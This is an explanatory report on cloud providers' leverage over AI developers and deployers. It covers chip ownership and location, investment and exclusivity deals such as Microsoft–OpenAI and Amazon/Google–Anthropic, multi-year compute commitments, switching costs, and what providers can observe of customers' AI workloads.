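# Cloud provider leverage over AI model developers and deployers

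## What do cloud providers control in AI, and what is their leverage?

Cloud providers rent out computing power, storage and software over a network. Training an AI model takes large numbers of specialised chips, and running the finished model for its users (inference) takes more. Few companies own enough of these chips, so AI depends on cloud providers. The largest are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, often called hyperscalers. Newer, smaller AI clouds, or "neoclouds", such as CoreWeave, mainly rent out AI chips. Cloud customers include AI developers, which train models, and deployers, the companies and public bodies that use a model in a product or service. A provider that can switch off a customer's machines or change the rental terms has some influence over what that customer does with AI. Governments increasingly try to use that influence for their own ends.

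### From a question to a chip

An online shop that offers shoppers an AI help window is the deployer of that application, though it has probably never trained a model. Its software sends shoppers' questions to a managed model platform, a cloud service that offers ready-made models on request, such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry. If the shop uses Claude on Bedrock, the AI developer Anthropic owns the model, while Amazon runs the service through which the shop reaches it. Anthropic gives up some control this way. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, explains that a developer may be unable to move the machines behind such a platform to other work, such as research.

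The platform runs on servers, which a customer with its own engineers can rent directly. In this arrangement, called infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the provider supplies raw computing power and the customer runs its own software on it. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models this way and run most of their own products on rented servers too. A deployer can also rent servers to run an open-weight model, which is one whose trained parameters anyone can download.

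The servers stand in data centres, large warehouses that can draw hundreds of megawatts of electricity. The company that rents out the servers often owns the building, but not always. For *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors went through the filings of Anthropic's business partners and found a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus owned by TeraWulf. In a separate deal, a financing vehicle bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Under contracts like these, an AI developer can depend on one company for the building and another for the chips.

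Chips are the bottom layer. The American company Nvidia leads in designing them, and TSMC in Taiwan dominates their manufacture. According to *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2024), ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes the lithography machines required for the most advanced chips. Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips, the TPU and the Trainium.

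The hyperscalers operate at nearly every one of these layers. Issues in Science and Technology's *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* gives the example of Google, which designs chips, rents out servers, trains the Gemini models and owns the search engine in which those models appear. Microsoft and Amazon cover a similar range. An AI developer that rents from any of them therefore rents from a competitor.

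### Which developers run on which clouds

The main difference among the leading AI developers is whether they rent computing power or belong to a company with its own machines. The table shows each developer's position in 2026 and Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power available to it in December 2025 (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). Computing power is measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023.

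| AI developer | Whose machines it uses | Estimated use, December 2025 (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rented, principally from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) |
| Google DeepMind | Google's own | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) |
| Anthropic | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google; from 2026 also SpaceX and CoreWeave | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Mostly Meta's own; Meta also rents from Google and CoreWeave | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) |
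| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | SpaceX's own | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) |

These estimates differ in quality. OpenAI has disclosed that its machines drew 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted that figure into chips. The main evidence for Anthropic is a memo in which OpenAI, a rival, guessed at 1.4 gigawatts. The range for Google DeepMind is wide because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips among its AI lab, its other products and its cloud customers.

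Anthropic's list of suppliers has since grown. Its IPO prospectus shows commitments to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing in the coming years, as reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). At least $389.9 billion of that goes to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, SpaceXAI and Microsoft. Anthropic also has deals with the smaller AI clouds Nscale and Lambda. SpaceX trains its own models but also rents machines to two of its rivals, Anthropic and Google.

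Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that these five laboratories together probably used less than half. Other uses include ranking advertisements and running models for deployers like the online shop.

### How much of the market the hyperscalers hold

The usual measure of a cloud provider's size is its share of revenue. Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group, a market research firm. AWS took 26% of it, Microsoft 19% and Google 16% (Haranas, *Cloud Market Share Q3*, 2026). Oracle and Alibaba had 4% each, SpaceX 3%, and CoreWeave and Anthropic 2% each. Many articles still quote Synergy's figures from a year earlier, which were 29% for AWS, 20% for Microsoft and 13% for Google (*Cloud Market Share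 Trends*, 2025). The three companies' combined share has hardly changed since then, but Google has gained about as much as AWS has lost.

These percentages are a poor measure of control over AI chips. Synergy counts infrastructure, platform services and hosted private clouds, according to TechInsights' *Cloud Infrastructure Services*, so a dollar that a bank spends on storing payroll data counts as much as a dollar spent on training a model. Chips that a company keeps for its own use are excluded because they bring in no cloud revenue. Meta is one of the world's largest owners of AI chips but has no share because it has no cloud division, while Anthropic has a 2% share and owns very little hardware.

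Epoch AI calculated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google was third by revenue but owned the most computing power, roughly a quarter of the world total, or about 5 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad.

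Chip ownership is also a flawed measure of leverage. A chip that Google uses to rank advertisements gives it no direct leverage over an outside developer, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not establish whether the big companies use more of their chips for rental, for their own laboratories or for their other products. Microsoft also rents machines from smaller AI clouds and re-rents them to its customers, so the company that contracts with a developer may not own the chips. For any particular developer, global chip totals matter less than who runs the machines its models run on and how soon it could find other machines.

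### Where the chips stand

Governments can also regulate the chips located in their territory. Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, who are connected with the Oxford Internet Institute, carried out the first census of where cloud providers' AI chips are. They used the websites and customer interfaces of three American providers (AWS, Microsoft and Google) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) to list every "cloud region" on offer in October 2023. A cloud region is a cluster of linked data centres in one area, and customers have to choose one when they rent. For each region, the researchers recorded which of five Nvidia chips were available. They also interviewed ten experts to check and explain the results.

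The study found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries had at least one of the AI chips surveyed, and China (27 regions) and the United States (22) together had almost as many as all the other countries combined. The newest chip, the H100, was available in nine regions, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues sorted the world's countries by the best chip they hosted. Seventeen countries, the "Compute North", had the A100 of 2020 or the H100, which are powerful enough for training large models. Besides the United States and China, every member of this group except India is in what is usually called the Global North. Another 13 countries, the "Compute South", had only the V100 of 2017, which is adequate for running models but slow for training them. They include Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Switzerland. Every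 other country is in the "Compute Desert", where none of the six providers' regions had any of these chips. A government in the Compute North could in principle demand an audit before a developer trains a model in its territory. A government in the Compute South could only control which models run there, and one in the Compute Desert has no local machines to regulate.

The team repeated the exercise in 2025 with nine providers, adding the European companies Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reported that they counted 225 regions, of which 132 in 33 countries had AI chips. Twenty-four of those countries had chips fit for training and nine had chips fit only for inference. The United States had 26 of the 132 regions, China 22 and the European Union 27. Brazil was the only host in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa. Because the list of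 providers changed, the two sets of totals do not show a trend.

Both counts record whether a type of chip is available in a region, not how many there are, so a region with ten chips is counted the same as one with a hundred thousand. Providers treat the quantities as highly confidential. None of the ten experts could or would give a number, though they generally agreed that American regions have more of any given chip than regions elsewhere. The first census also left out Google's TPUs and private clusters such as Meta's. The division between training chips and the rest is only approximate. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which now runs an automated version of the count, lists the V100 in its *AI compute* data as good enough for fine-tuning (adapting an existing model), so countries in the "Compute South" could do some development of their own.

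### What leverage is

A cloud provider has leverage over a customer when it can change what the customer does because the customer would lose more than the provider if service ended. If AWS dropped the online shop, the shop would lose its help window, while AWS, which had $46 billion of sales in one quarter, would lose almost nothing. Anthropic depends on its providers far more than the shop does, but it also spent about $12 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to figures Kahn took from the prospectus, so a provider that cut it off would lose one of the industry's largest customers. Leverage over a famous developer may therefore be weaker than leverage over a small, little-known deployer. Investments and the cost of moving to another cloud also shift the balance.

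Providers can use their position in four ways.

- Refusing or suspending service. SpaceX can end its contract with Anthropic, worth $1.25 billion a month, on ninety days' notice (as can Anthropic), according to Cape Fear Advisors.
- Setting conditions. A deployer may have to add filters to its chatbot to comply with the provider's acceptable use policy, the part of a cloud contract that lists forbidden uses.
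- Setting price and priority when capacity is scarce. Demand for the output of AI models appears to be growing much faster than supply, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June, and a provider with too few chips chooses which customer waits.
- Observing and reporting. A provider that sees one customer keep thousands of chips busy for weeks can guess that it is training a large model, and can tell the authorities.

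The second of these and some of the third depend on the threat of cutting a customer off, since a customer with an equally good alternative could ignore the conditions and leave. Observation doesn't depend on that threat, because a provider can watch and report even a customer that is free to leave at any time.

### Acting alone and acting for a government

A provider acts on its own account when it enforces its contract for its own reasons, for example because a customer has stopped paying or has embarrassed it. The customer can dispute the decision under the contract or move to another provider. If AWS drops the online shop for breaking its terms, the shop can try Google Cloud.

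When a government requires the suspension, the customer has fewer providers to switch to. A provider that refuses risks legal penalties, and the same order can bind every other provider under that government's authority. If the United States forbade American companies to serve the shop, Microsoft and Google would have to turn it away as well. Officials may also press a provider without issuing an order, or a provider may act early in the hope of avoiding one, and the customer may never find out whether the decision was the provider's own.

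Governments also have power beyond their own territory because, as Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out, cloud providers have to obey the laws of their home country as well as those of the country where a data centre stands. The US CLOUD Act of 2018, for instance, lets American law enforcement agencies obtain warrants for data that American companies hold anywhere in the world, and China's National Intelligence Law may have a similar effect.

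In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) ask three questions about a country: how much AI computing power is on its territory, which countries' companies own the data centres, and which countries' companies supplied the chips. Many of the 33 countries in their census have AI computing power on their territory but depend largely on foreign-owned data centres. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI chips on their own territory that were run by a domestic cloud provider, although the number may be higher because the census left out small local firms.

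## What ties AI developers to their cloud providers, and what loosens the ties?

An AI developer that leaves its cloud provider has to find other chips, adapt its software to them and, in many cases, keep paying for machines it no longer uses. Most of these difficulties come from agreements the developer signed when it needed money and computing power quickly. The same agreements often make the provider a part-owner of the developer, so a break would hurt the provider too.

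The most detailed account of such agreements comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition and consumer protection agency. In January 2024 it ordered five companies to hand over information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) covers what the companies supplied up to September 2024. To protect trade secrets, the staff often wrote that "at least one" partnership had a certain term, so readers cannot always tell which companies agreed to it.

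### Investments that come back as cloud spending

A provider buys shares in a developer or lends it money, and the developer promises to spend a set sum on the provider's cloud. The provider keeps any shares it bought, and part of its investment returns to it as revenue, which the FTC staff call circular spending.

By January 2025 Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's, more than Google had invested in it. The only public figure for OpenAI's commitment to Microsoft was "billions". One provider had said publicly that separate teams negotiated its investment and its cloud contract, but the staff found documents in which several companies treated the two as linked. One provider listed a large cloud commitment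 first among its reasons for the partnership. A provider also noted that it risked little by building machines for its partner, because it could rent them to others or use them itself if the partner ran out of money.

More recent investments arrive in stages, on terms that give Amazon and Google some influence over Anthropic's finances as well as its computing capacity. Under an agreement of April 2026, Amazon bought about $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and offered up to $15 billion more, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Amazon invests the additional money in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under their contracts. Google bought about $10 billion of shares and offered up to $20 billion more until December 2030, on conditions that include revenue targets. Google can postpone payments if Anthropic misses those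 targets. Anthropic has exceeded them in the past, but outsiders can't judge how demanding they are, because Anthropic blacked out both Google's revenue targets and Amazon's capacity milestones in the published contracts, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

The shares carry few votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of shares without voting rights. A company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust elects a majority of the board. The investment agreements also limit Amazon to 12% of Anthropic and Google to 14.99%, although each can waive its own limit. Microsoft had a closer view of OpenAI's decisions. It held an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person sat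 on both companies' boards for more than three years.

A large shareholding also gives the provider a reason to keep the developer in business. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper in April 2026. Amazon would probably lose part of that value if it stopped serving Anthropic.

### Exclusivity and how Microsoft lost it

An exclusivity clause stops a developer from renting elsewhere, so when its provider runs short of chips, the developer has to wait. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019. The companies confirmed in 2023 that Azure would run all of OpenAI's research and products. Microsoft also built a supercomputer that only OpenAI could use. The arrangement became strained as demand grew. FTC staff cite an October 2024 report that OpenAI's leaders thought Microsoft was too slow to supply servers.

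The two companies loosened the arrangement in steps. They first replaced exclusivity with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could rent capacity from another provider only if Microsoft declined to supply it. Microsoft gave up this right in late 2025, when the companies changed their agreement so that OpenAI could become a for-profit business. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), OpenAI said at the same time that it would spend $250 billion on Azure. Microsoft kept its exclusive access to OpenAI's models, which was to last until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined level of AI that can match people at most work.

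A further amendment in April 2026 ended that exclusive access too. OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership* explains that OpenAI can now offer all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. It remains the primary cloud partner, and new products appear first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot, and chooses not to, support what they require.

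Microsoft's shares fell about 3% on the news while Amazon's and Alphabet's rose slightly, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*. This suggests investors had placed some value on exclusivity, though one day's share prices are weak evidence. OpenAI is now free to use other clouds, but it is still committed to spending $250 billion on Azure.

The FTC staff also found milder restrictions. At least one partnership effectively barred the developer from releasing a model on its own service before offering it on the partner's cloud, or from saving a better version for customers who bought directly. One provider also described seeking equal treatment on features, pricing and marketing. Terms like these don't stop a developer from using other clouds, but they make it harder to draw customers away from the partner's platform.

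### Revenue shares

Revenue shares can run in either direction. A provider may take a cut when it sells the developer's model on its platform, and a developer may owe the provider a percentage of its own sales. Until April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI each paid the other a share. Now only OpenAI pays, at the same percentage, until 2030 and up to a fixed total. Under the earlier terms, OpenAI's payments would have ended when it achieved AGI. A developer that owes a share of its direct sales still owes it after moving its computing to another cloud.

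The provider's cut is also payment for selling the developer's models. When the online shop uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon bills the shop and keeps part of the money. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts the full bill as revenue and records the cloud provider's share as a sales and marketing cost. Anthropic also sells Claude this way through Azure and Google Cloud. The FTC staff's documents show that developers want these platforms because they bring in businesses that already have a cloud account. A developer that left a provider could therefore lose customers even if it quickly replaced the chips.

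### Commitments to spend

The largest financial ties are multi-year commitments to buy computing power. Their terms can vary widely, as Anthropic's main commitments show. The amounts for the three hyperscalers come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and those for SpaceX come from Zinner.

| Provider | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
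| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to put it right |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to put it right |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | If Microsoft breaches the contract; Anthropic can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
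| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after first periods that end in January and March 2027 |

The first three amounts are minimums that Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the machines. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference, subject to some adjustments. For example, if a contract required $10 billion of spending and the developer used only $7 billion of computing power, it would still owe the remaining $3 billion. A developer that moved all its work elsewhere would pay for two sets of machines until the first contract ended.

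These commitments have grown quickly. In 2023 Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years, an average of $0.8 billion a year. The current minimum averages $11 billion a year over ten years. The commitment to Microsoft was $30 billion when the companies announced it in November 2025, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and has since risen by half. Anthropic has also ordered more TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031 from several suppliers, including Google, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion.

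Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, came to $900.9 billion in November 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or roughly $68 billion a year at that pace, and it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its own customers have committed to far less, with about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come as of June. Many of them can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn pointed out.

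A minimum commitment gives both the developer and the provider a financial reason to continue the relationship. If Anthropic leaves of its own accord, Amazon can still collect the money. If Amazon switched off the machines without good cause, it would probably be in breach, and Anthropic could then cancel, leaving Amazon without a large payment.

### Software and data

A developer can't simply copy its software from one type of AI chip to another. Training or running a large model requires dividing calculations among many chips, and engineers write low-level programs to fit those calculations to a chip's memory and circuits. To change chips, they have to rewrite or adjust these programs, check that the model's answers are still as good, then move live traffic over in stages.

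Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, works only with Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia estimated in 2023 that four million developers used it. Alternatives include Triton, which OpenAI released in 2021. Software written for Nvidia chips ties a developer to Nvidia more than to any one cloud provider, because both hyperscalers and smaller AI clouds rent out those chips.

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips can create a stronger tie to the provider. When the FTC staff wrote their report, customers could use these chips only through the clouds of the companies that designed them. A developer that had adapted its software to Trainium would have had to change chips to leave AWS. The restriction has since weakened for TPUs, because a financing vehicle has bought some and leases them to Anthropic.

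Providers and developers also design chips together. Anthropic works with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design company, on future versions of Trainium. Anthropic may get a chip that suits its models better than anything it could rent elsewhere, and Amazon gets advice from one of the most demanding users of AI chips. At least one provider also saw its partnership as a way to keep a leading developer from training only on a competitor's chips.

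Fees for moving data out of a cloud are a much smaller obstacle for a large developer. Providers usually let customers bring data in for free but charge by the gigabyte to take it out, though some laws now limit these fees. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, the pieces of words that a language model processes. At roughly four bytes a token, that is 60,000 gigabytes of text, which would cost $3,000 to move at an illustrative price of five cents a gigabyte. At the same price, moving a finished model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each would cost $100. Even a thousand times as much training data would cost only $3 million to move, a tiny fraction of a $110 billion spending commitment.

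Data transfer fees matter more to deployers than to developers. At $0.05 per gigabyte, an online shop with 500,000 gigabytes of product videos and customer records would pay $25,000 to move them to another cloud. If it left them in place and used a model on another cloud, it would pay each time it sent data to that model. Its software may also depend on the first provider's databases and security tools, which could take more work to replace than the model.

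### Access to the developer's technology

The FTC staff found that several partnerships also let providers see the developer's models, training methods or source code, in some cases with the right to test or sell products based on them. At least one partnership had employees work inside the partner company, and one company called these employees the main way of passing on technical knowledge. At least one provider had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. One provider received weekly figures on its partner's revenue. Another expected to learn from its partner's needs, years in advance, what kind of AI infrastructure to build.

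This information reduces what the provider would lose if the relationship ended. In November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the people, computing power, data and rights to continue the work itself. He was boasting publicly during a crisis at OpenAI, and owning the rights to a model doesn't guarantee that another team can develop the next one equally well. But Microsoft could at least have kept selling the existing models.

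The providers also compete with their partners, and one of them described its partnership as a bridge until its own model became competitive. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own computing needs first, and could learn things about its business that help them compete with it. The three companies are also customers for Anthropic's models, which gives them a reason to keep those models available.

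Partnerships can also affect developers outside them. One provider wrote in an internal document that a few large customers with steep discounts were taking a disproportionate share of its scarce AI chips. A provider wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods and couldn't sign long contracts. The FTC staff suggested that a provider with a stake in one developer might limit the computing power available to other developers, but didn't establish that any provider had done so because of its stake.

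Two FTC commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, supported publishing the report because it revealed how the partnerships worked, but they objected to its section on possible effects. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson, joined by Holyoak, called that section speculation and argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry. The staff themselves wrote that analyzing the effects on competition was beyond the report's scope. Their account of the contract terms is strong evidence because it rests on the companies' own documents. Their concern about switching costs is plausible, but they did not measure those costs, and the best-known exclusivity arrangement has since ended.

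### Using several clouds

A developer with several providers can move some of its work when one of them fails to deliver or makes an unwelcome demand. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and graphics chips from Nvidia and AMD. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent years building software that assigns each job to a suitable chip on one of its clouds. The software lowers costs and makes Anthropic less dependent on any single supplier. Anthropic has also already done much of the adaptation that another developer would have to begin after breaking with a provider.

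Anthropic's minimum commitments to the three hyperscalers total $276.2 billion, about 31% of its obligations in early November. Some of the rest will also go to them, because Anthropic can spend more than the minimum and has ordered further TPU capacity. But no single hyperscaler supplies everything for Anthropic, whereas Microsoft once did for OpenAI.

A developer with several cloud contracts may still have no spare machines. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* argued that Anthropic's range of suppliers gives it more room for error than a smaller laboratory has, but distinguished capacity under contract from capacity that is powered, permitted and operating. If Anthropic's other machines are already busy, it can move work from Amazon to Google only by dropping something else, such as a training run. It would then keep its most valuable services running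 but could fall behind on its next model.

### Smaller clouds, SpaceX and developers' own data centres

Smaller AI clouds let developers add capacity without buying more from a hyperscaler, but hyperscalers sometimes depend on these clouds too. According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in October 2026 that some of the chips it was renting from other companies would arrive late. If a developer rented from both Microsoft and Microsoft's supplier, the same delay could affect both contracts.

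SpaceX has become a far larger alternative for Anthropic. Once it has delivered all the promised capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, the bill will be about $3.1 billion a month, or around $37 billion a year. That is slightly more than the three hyperscalers' combined minimums average per year. Because the SpaceX contracts are easier to end, Anthropic won't have to keep paying for years for machines it no longer wants. But SpaceX also has less contractual reason to stay than Amazon or Google, and from early 2027 it could withdraw a very large amount of computing power within three months.

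Anthropic is also setting up data centres under a programme called Anthropic Direct. Outside companies will provide the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. Forlini puts the lease payments at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. Under this arrangement, Anthropic no longer needs a hyperscaler to run the machines, but it depends on landlords, equipment lessors and lenders instead.

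Broadcom, an American chip company, is the most important of these. It leases equipment to Anthropic and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt instead of cash rent. The debt carries interest of 9% a year, or 13% if issued during what the contract calls a breach period, and the interest is added to the debt. Broadcom doesn't sell a rival chatbot, so it has less reason than Google to hold Anthropic back. But as a creditor, it could gain a good deal of influence if Anthropic struggled to pay.

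Few other companies could follow this route. A developer needs enough steady work to fill a data centre, and enough credit to lease the equipment years before it knows how many customers it will have. A second cloud account is usually more practical protection for a small developer or an online shop.

### How much the providers need their customers

A cloud provider's backlog is the value of signed contracts it has not yet fulfilled. Investors use it to judge future sales, and providers can point to it when they borrow to build data centres. Sean calculates that Anthropic's $110 billion commitment equals about 19% of the roughly $578 billion backlog that AWS reported at the end of September 2026.

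That percentage overstates how much AWS depends on Anthropic in any one year, because the backlog counts all ten years of the contract at once. The minimum averages $11 billion a year, which would be about 6% of AWS's sales if they stayed at $46 billion a quarter. Losing Anthropic would be a serious setback for AWS but would leave most of its business intact. However, Anthropic could spend well above the minimum, and if it left, AWS would have to find other uses for machines it had built with Anthropic in mind.

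Google's dependence on Anthropic is harder to judge. Cape Fear Advisors found that Google's and Amazon's largest deals with Anthropic appear in the suppliers' own filings only as part of a total. OpenAI's $250 billion commitment suggests that Microsoft relies heavily on OpenAI for future cloud sales. The provider that told the FTC it could resell its partner's machines was probably right while chips were scarce. But if several large developers cut their spending at once, it might not find anyone to take the machines at the old price.

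### A worked bargaining example

In this invented example, a developer earns $30 billion a year, half of it from services that run on one provider's cloud. If the provider ends the contract and the developer needs six months to replace the capacity, the developer could lose $7.5 billion in revenue. The provider loses a contract worth $12 billion a year, but rents the chips to someone else after three months.

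A deployer has $2 million in annual revenue, all of which depends on an open-weight model running on rented servers. It can move the model to another provider in a week. If it does, the old provider rents out the few freed chips almost immediately.

| Company | Yearly revenue affected | Time to replace it | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $15 billion | 6 months | Up to $7.5 billion |
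| Developer's provider | $12 billion | 3 months | $3 billion |
| Deployer | $2 million | 1 week | About $38,000 |
| Deployer's provider | Very little | Almost none | Almost nothing |

The developer would lose two and a half times as much as its provider, so the provider has leverage. But the provider would lose $3 billion by carrying out a threat. The developer knows this, so it might doubt a threat over a minor breach of the rules but believe one over unpaid bills or a serious legal risk.

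The deployer's provider can end the service at almost no cost to itself, so its threats are credible. But they are fairly weak, because the deployer would lose about 2% of its annual revenue, compared with 25% for the developer. It would switch providers rather than accept a demand that cost it much more than $38,000. A small customer that can leave quickly may therefore have more freedom than a large one that can't. If the deployer relied on a closed model that only one provider offered, it might need months to rebuild and test its product, and it would lose much more.

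The time needed to find a replacement matters as much as the size of the contract. The provider would lose more than the developer if, in a chip glut, it needed more than seven and a half months to rent out the machines, or if the developer could replace the service in less than about ten weeks. A chip shortage has the opposite effect, because the provider finds new customers sooner and the developer waits longer for machines.

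The example counts lost revenue, not lost profit. During the six months the developer would also save up to $6 billion in contract payments, so its net loss could be as little as $1.5 billion before it paid for new machines. The provider would save much less, because it would still be paying for the idle chips and buildings. On the other hand, some of the developer's customers might never return, and a delayed training run could reduce its sales for years. The example also assumes that another provider is willing to serve the developer, which might not be true if a government had ordered the break.

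The example also leaves out the provider's shares in the developer. A 5% fall in the value of Amazon's stake in Anthropic from its April 2026 level would have cost Amazon about $3.7 billion on paper, more than the provider in the example loses in rent.

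## What can a cloud provider see of the AI work on its machines?

A cloud provider can enforce a condition only if it can tell whether the customer is complying. How much it can tell depends mostly on what the customer rents. On a rented server, the provider knows who is paying, for how many chips and for how long, but it doesn't normally look at the work. On a managed model platform, the provider's own systems handle every prompt and response. Hardware encryption can hide a customer's data even from the provider.

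| What the provider can see | Rented servers | Managed model platform | Rented servers with hardware encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and payments | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amount of computing | Chips and hours | Number and size of requests | Chips and hours |
| Prompts and outputs | Readable in principle, but normally off limits | Yes; the provider keeps and reviews some of them | No, if the encryption works |

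### Rented servers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what providers record, based on their privacy policies and six interviews. Providers collect names, billing addresses, card details and the IP addresses from which customers connect. A customer can falsify much of this. The bill is more reliable, because the provider itself assigns the chips and counts the hours. Providers also measure power draw and the traffic between servers to keep their machines running well, and some record how busy each chip is.

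Cloud providers do not normally collect a customer's code, training data or training settings. Under the usual terms, a provider opens customer content only with permission, to keep the service working, or when the law compels it. Privacy law adds further limits. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, generally lets a provider use personal data it handles for a customer only on that customer's instructions. If the online shop kept its shoppers' addresses on a rented server, AWS could not lawfully search them to learn about the shop's AI.

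A provider that has access to a developer's source code through a partnership may learn more from the code than from its own machines. If Microsoft rents servers from a smaller AI cloud and re-rents them to others, the smaller cloud may know only that its customer is Microsoft.

### Managed model platforms

When a shopper types a question into the online shop's help window, the text reaches Amazon's machines in readable form, because the model has to process it. The shop's privacy therefore depends on whether Amazon keeps the text and on who may look at it.

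In the spring of 2026, AWS still promised in *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* that Bedrock stored neither prompts nor outputs and that no person had access to them. That changed in June for Claude Fable 5, for which Anthropic required 30 days' storage and human review. Customers at first had to let AWS share their data with Anthropic. Under the current rules in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps prompts and outputs for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days and may review them, but does not pass them to Anthropic. Customers must agree to this before using these models, although AWS exempts some eligible businesses. Anthropic was therefore able to change the privacy terms that AWS offers its own customers, even though Anthropic depends on AWS for chips.

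Most other models on Bedrock do not require human review, and AWS keeps nothing for some of them, such as Claude Opus 4.8. For most OpenAI models, AWS stores only the traffic that its automated checks flag, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. That page also limits human review of Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 to flagged traffic, but the data retention page allows AWS to review any request.

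Microsoft automatically checks prompts and outputs on Foundry as they pass through. If its software finds signs of abuse, it may select a sample for closer review, which is also automated by default. Microsoft employees can read only text that the system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern of use. Approved customers can turn off storage and human review, but automated review may continue. Microsoft promises not to give the text to OpenAI, or to use it to train foundation models without permission.

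In Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, Google makes a similar promise about training, but it may log prompts to its own models to look for abuse. Google Cloud keeps prompts and responses for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for up to 30 days, as AWS does for Fable.

### Confidential computing

While a model runs on an ordinary server, its parameters, prompts and outputs are unencrypted in the server's memory. Someone who controls the server's underlying software or has physical access to the machine could read them, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains. The provider's contract may forbid this, but the hardware does not prevent it.

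Confidential computing adds a technical barrier. The hardware encrypts data moving between the main processor and the AI chip, and runs the work in a protected area that the provider's software cannot enter. Before sending anything, the customer can ask the hardware for a signed report that shows whether the protection is on. *CloakLM* (2026) notes that Nvidia's design does not require the customer to trust the cloud provider.

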